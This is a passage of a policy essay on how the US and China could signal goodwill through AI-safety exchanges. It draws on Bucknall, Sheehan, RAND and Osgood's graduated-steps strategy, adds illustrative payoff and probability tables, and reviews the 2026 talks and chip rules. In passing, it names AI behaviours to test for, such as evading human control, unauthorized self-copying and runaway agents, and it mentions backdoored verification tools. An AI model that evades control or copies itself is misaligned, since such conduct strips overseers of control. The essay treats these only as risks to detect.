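| Series rather than one large step | Stronger if each step has its own cost | Weaker once it becomes routine | Less suspicious if the terms stay the same |

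### The safest things to share prove the least

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of safety research where rivals could cooperate at low risk. They asked whether work in each area could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

Research on verification is one of two areas they judged easier to cooperate on than the others. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The two sides can restrict the check to facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, lets countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data center might still notice what hardware it has and how its owners protect it. One partner could also hide a backdoor in a jointly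 built verification mechanism. To reduce that risk, the two sides could develop the mechanism as open-source software and pay outsiders to look for faults.

The other easier area is protocols, which are written procedures such as a shared definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights. These mostly codify what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The main danger is that governments will push for standards that suit their own companies.

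Cooperating on shared infrastructure is harder, because a partner can use the same computers and software to build more powerful AI, or can tamper with them. Evaluations can also reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps an evaluator learn what it can do, but it also made models better at many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a target to aim for. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in testing whether a model produces false or biased content, or in evaluating the systems that monitor a model, but they don't rule out cooperation in the harder areas.

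The study examines the risks of cooperation, not what a rival would infer from an offer in each area. In the earlier model, an offer is evidence of goodwill only if a dominance-seeking state would lose more by making it than a well-meaning state would. By that logic, the riskiest areas for cooperation should roughly be those where an offer is the strongest evidence of goodwill.

| Area | Main risk between rivals | Probable value as evidence of goodwill |
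|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Standards that favor one side | Very low, since any state can afford it |
| Verification research | Exposing hardware and security | Low for the research, high for accepting inspection |
| Evaluations | Revealing how to draw out dangerous abilities | Higher for more sensitive tests |
| Infrastructure | Misuse and tampering | High if it includes scarce computing power |

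Sheehan argues that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is clearly worth sharing, and that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Offering it would therefore be poor evidence of goodwill, since Americans would have reason to offer it even without any. The percentages are only illustrative, and there is no agreed scale for measuring safety or capability.

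Suppose the gain in safety from sharing a technique is worth 1.5 to any offering state. Each percent the technique adds to the rival's capability reduces that value by 0.1 for a benign state and by 0.3 for a dominance-seeking state, which cares more about its lead. At 2 percent, sharing is worth 1.3 to the benign state and 0.9 to the dominance-seeking state, so both share and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. At 10 percent, sharing is worth 0.5 to the benign state and −1.5 to the dominance-seeking state, so only the benign state shares. Above 15 percent, neither does. A state that wanted to show goodwill with a technique alone would therefore have to share one that adds between 5 and 15 percent, which is the kind a cautious adviser would tell it to withhold.

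Verification partly solves this problem. Any state can join research on how to inspect data centers without giving up much, but a state that planned a secret bid for superiority would have a lot to lose by letting inspectors in. Joint research could therefore prepare for later inspections, which would be a much stronger signal, without either side having to make its rival's AI more capable.

### Confidence in the rival's understanding

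The conflict between safety and credibility matters less if the sender isn't trying to prove its good intentions. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed such an approach, "AI safety in parallel", in July 2026. Each country would make its own AI safer because it considered this essential to its own security, whatever the other did. The two would exchange information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control, and would treat binding agreements as a bonus.

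Sheehan considers trust between the United States and China unrealistic and unnecessary. The exchanges should build each side's confidence that the other understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them. American officials shouldn't take at their word Chinese counterparts who say they are testing for a risk, but a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about it.

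Expertise is hard to fake. Suppose an American official is 40 percent sure that a Chinese institute tests AI systems for self-copying. The official asks which false alarms gave the institute the most trouble. If 90 percent of people who have run such tests could answer well, but only 15 percent of bluffers could, a good answer raises the official's estimate to 80 percent. It is almost no evidence about whether China wants to dominate Asia.

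Confidence in a rival's safeguards can reduce the pressure to race. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety to go faster, which gives each side more reason to do the same. Regular exchanges would also make any single offer look less like panic. But a government that fully understands the danger may still race if it expects its rival to.

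Sheehan opposes using the exchanges as leverage, and thinks the United States should refuse if China offers to do more on safety only in return for looser chip controls. A government that adopts safety measures as a grudging concession won't put in the sustained work they require. Bargaining would also obscure the signal, because Washington could no longer tell whether Chinese officials cared about a test or about the chips they would get for running it.

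RAND agrees on starting early but would share less. Its January 2025 commentary recommends that Americans get to know Chinese experts now, even if they only meet to restate what they agree on, because later cooperation may depend on those relationships. They could discuss risk management, when a system's behavior becomes unacceptable, or how to run a safety institute. The United States might also learn about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

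RAND objects to technical sharing because it could also advance China's AI capabilities. Interpretability research, for example, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most American methods themselves, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter. Sheehan would allow technical exchanges that heavily favor safety, and fall back on broader discussions of testing if those exchanges seemed too risky.

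The case against sharing anything extends RAND's concerns. RAND also worries that safer systems would encourage risk-taking, and admits that even some nontechnical cooperation could have this effect. A Chinese military that trusts its AI more will use it for more tasks, including in a war against the United States. If nobody can predict which insights would help the rival, the safest rule might be to offer none.

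This argument is strong for unpublished interpretability tools and for methods that draw out a model's hidden abilities. It is much weaker for a shared definition of an AI incident, which would hardly speed up Chinese development and could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Refusing all contact would also leave both governments guessing about each other's safeguards, which Sheehan expects to make them reckless.

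### Osgood's graduated steps

Sheehan and RAND both favor starting small, but neither explains how exchanges should grow or what the sender should do if it gets nothing back. The American psychologist Charles Osgood addressed both problems for nuclear rivals in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). His strategy is usually called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

One side first announces a plan to reduce tension through a series of steps. Before each step, it declares what it will do and when, and invites a response without making the step conditional on one. It then acts on schedule, in a way the other side can check. It continues for a while even if the other side doesn't respond. If the other side does respond, the next step can be larger and riskier. If the other side attacks or exploits a step, the first side resists firmly, but only enough to restore the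 earlier balance. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength that no single step could be fatal.

President Kennedy's diplomacy in 1963 followed a similar course. In June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and the two countries signed the partial test ban in August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment", but it came so soon after the Cuban missile crisis that its effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis.

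A sequence of AI safety exchanges could begin with a published schedule and a list of things the United States would not share, such as model weights. The table shows four possible steps with invented values. Each value is the sender's gain from a safer rival minus what the sender loses by taking the step, assuming China uses what it receives and gives nothing in return.

| Step by the United States | Response it invites from China | Value to a benign sender | Value to a dominance-seeking sender |
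|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishes its definition of a serious loss of control | Publish its own | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Describes a failure in an American model and how engineers fixed it | Describe a failure in a Chinese model | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Delivers a test for unauthorized self-copying, with code and results | Report whether the test works on Chinese models | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Lets Chinese evaluators work with unpublished tests | Do the same for American evaluators | −2 | −8 |

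Either kind of government would take the first two steps out of self-interest, so they prove nothing about intent. A dominance-seeking government would take step 3 only if it expected to gain more than 1 from being trusted. It would lose a lot by taking step 4, but that is also the first step a benign government can't justify without a response.

After three steps without a response, a benign United States would still be better off by 4 because China's AI would be safer. The strategy fails at step 4 if China has taken everything without giving anything back.

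If China didn't respond to several steps in a row, Washington would have good reason to expect more silence. Suppose Washington starts out 50 percent sure that China would reciprocate in good faith. It also thinks that a China willing to reciprocate would visibly respond to any one step 60 percent of the time, while a China interested only in taking would respond 10 percent of the time. Washington's estimate would then fall to 31 percent after one silence, 16 percent after two and 8 percent after three.

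If Washington took step 4 anyway, Beijing might conclude that it never had to give anything in return. Stopping without warning might instead lead Beijing to conclude that the earlier gifts had been a disguised trade. Washington could avoid much of this trouble by announcing at the start that the first three steps were unconditional and the fourth depended on a response. It could then keep offering things like the first three for as long as it wanted.

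Silence might also be misleading, because a Chinese laboratory could run the test, fix its model and tell nobody. Washington should therefore invite a response that is easy to give and easy to see, such as confirming that the test ran.

An exchange can fade even when both sides reciprocate honestly. This happens if each side values the other's steps at only two thirds of what the giver does, and returns as much as it thinks it received. A first step worth 9 then brings a response worth 6, followed by steps worth 4 and 2.7, each by its giver's estimate. Osgood's instruction to continue for a while without matching each response exactly is partly a protection against this.

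### What the two governments exchanged in 2026

The official talks of 2026 began with a much looser plan. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI. Global Times reported that officials held the first round in September, during trade consultations that also covered tariffs. That setting made it harder to keep safety separate from bargaining. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

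After the summit in Washington later that month, the two governments described their new dialogue and incident channel slightly differently. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it AI and promised the exchange "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the leaders' talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

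The incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that, before the summit, Bessent had named runaway AI agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to agree. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November session to settle that, along with how quickly each side had to report, what information it had to share and what would happen if it didn't comply.

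On September 28, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the dialogue would be sufficient. He said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the closest either government had come to publicly offering alignment techniques. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" but that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

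Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but hadn't defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

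In an interview the next day, Bessent listed the leaders' agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions neither an exchange of testing practices nor a separate session of the dialogue. On November 24, a caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), still described the next session as due that month.

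It is unclear whether the November session took place. The White House might count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange it had promised by November. These accounts describe agreements to talk, a reporting channel and a shared principle about military decisions. They do not describe either government giving the other any tests, data or results, though officials may have exchanged some in private. As a public signal, Bessent's plan remained a statement of what he expected to happen.

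### A stricter chip rule in the same week

On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The rule requires licenses for such chips in data centers, even those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on November 19, the day of the summit between Trump and Xi, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

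A Chinese official would probably have found the rule, which suggested that Washington wanted to keep its lead, more believable than Bessent's plan, which suggested cooperation. The rule was legally binding and could lose American companies business, whereas Washington had so far given up nothing for the plan.

The two policies are still consistent, because a government may want its rival's AI to be both safe and weak. Suppose Beijing considers three explanations equally likely: the United States wants mutual security, it wants superiority but sincerely fears runaway AI, or it uses safety talks only to gain an advantage. The second column shows the probability that each kind of government would propose an exchange of testing practices, and the third shows the probability that it would tighten chip controls in the same week. All the probabilities are invented.

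| Explanation | Chance of proposing the exchange | Chance of tightening chip controls | Probability after the proposal alone | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants mutual security | 0.6 | 0.2 | 37.5% | 15% |
| Wants superiority, fears runaway AI | 0.6 | 0.7 | 37.5% | 51% |
| Wants only an advantage from the talks | 0.4 | 0.7 | 25% | 34% |

The chip rule removes most of the evidence of goodwill here and makes a trick more likely. But the probability that Washington sincerely wants China's AI to stay under control (the sum of the first two rows) falls only from 75 to 66 percent, so Beijing would still have good reason to accept a test and try it. The rule also makes the proposal look less like weakness, because a government ready to make concessions out of fear would be unlikely to tighten controls three days before a summit.

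Chinese officials might also doubt that both policies were part of one plan. Bessent had to play down differences between his Treasury Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. If the departments disagreed, the rule would be weaker evidence of Trump's own intentions, but Beijing would have more reason to wonder whether the Treasury could deliver what it had proposed. Trump's assurance that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" can't remove that doubt, since his successors need not feel bound by it. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

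China also objected that week to a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. When a reporter asked on November 16 whether the declaration would affect the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). When a government offers safety methods to its rival while writing principles with its allies, the rival has some reason to think the government wants to teach it rather than work with it as an equal.

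The summit went ahead anyway. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, an honor that, by Ng's account, he had given no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Beijing evidently tolerates talks alongside restrictions, perhaps because it expects the two to come together. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts still expected the new curbs to test the fragile détente.

Osgood's method could modestly improve the offer. A government can keep its defenses, which in Washington's view would include chip controls, but it must carry out each friendly step on the date it announced. If American officials had delivered even one useful test in Shenzhen, their Chinese counterparts would have had something to examine besides the chip rule.
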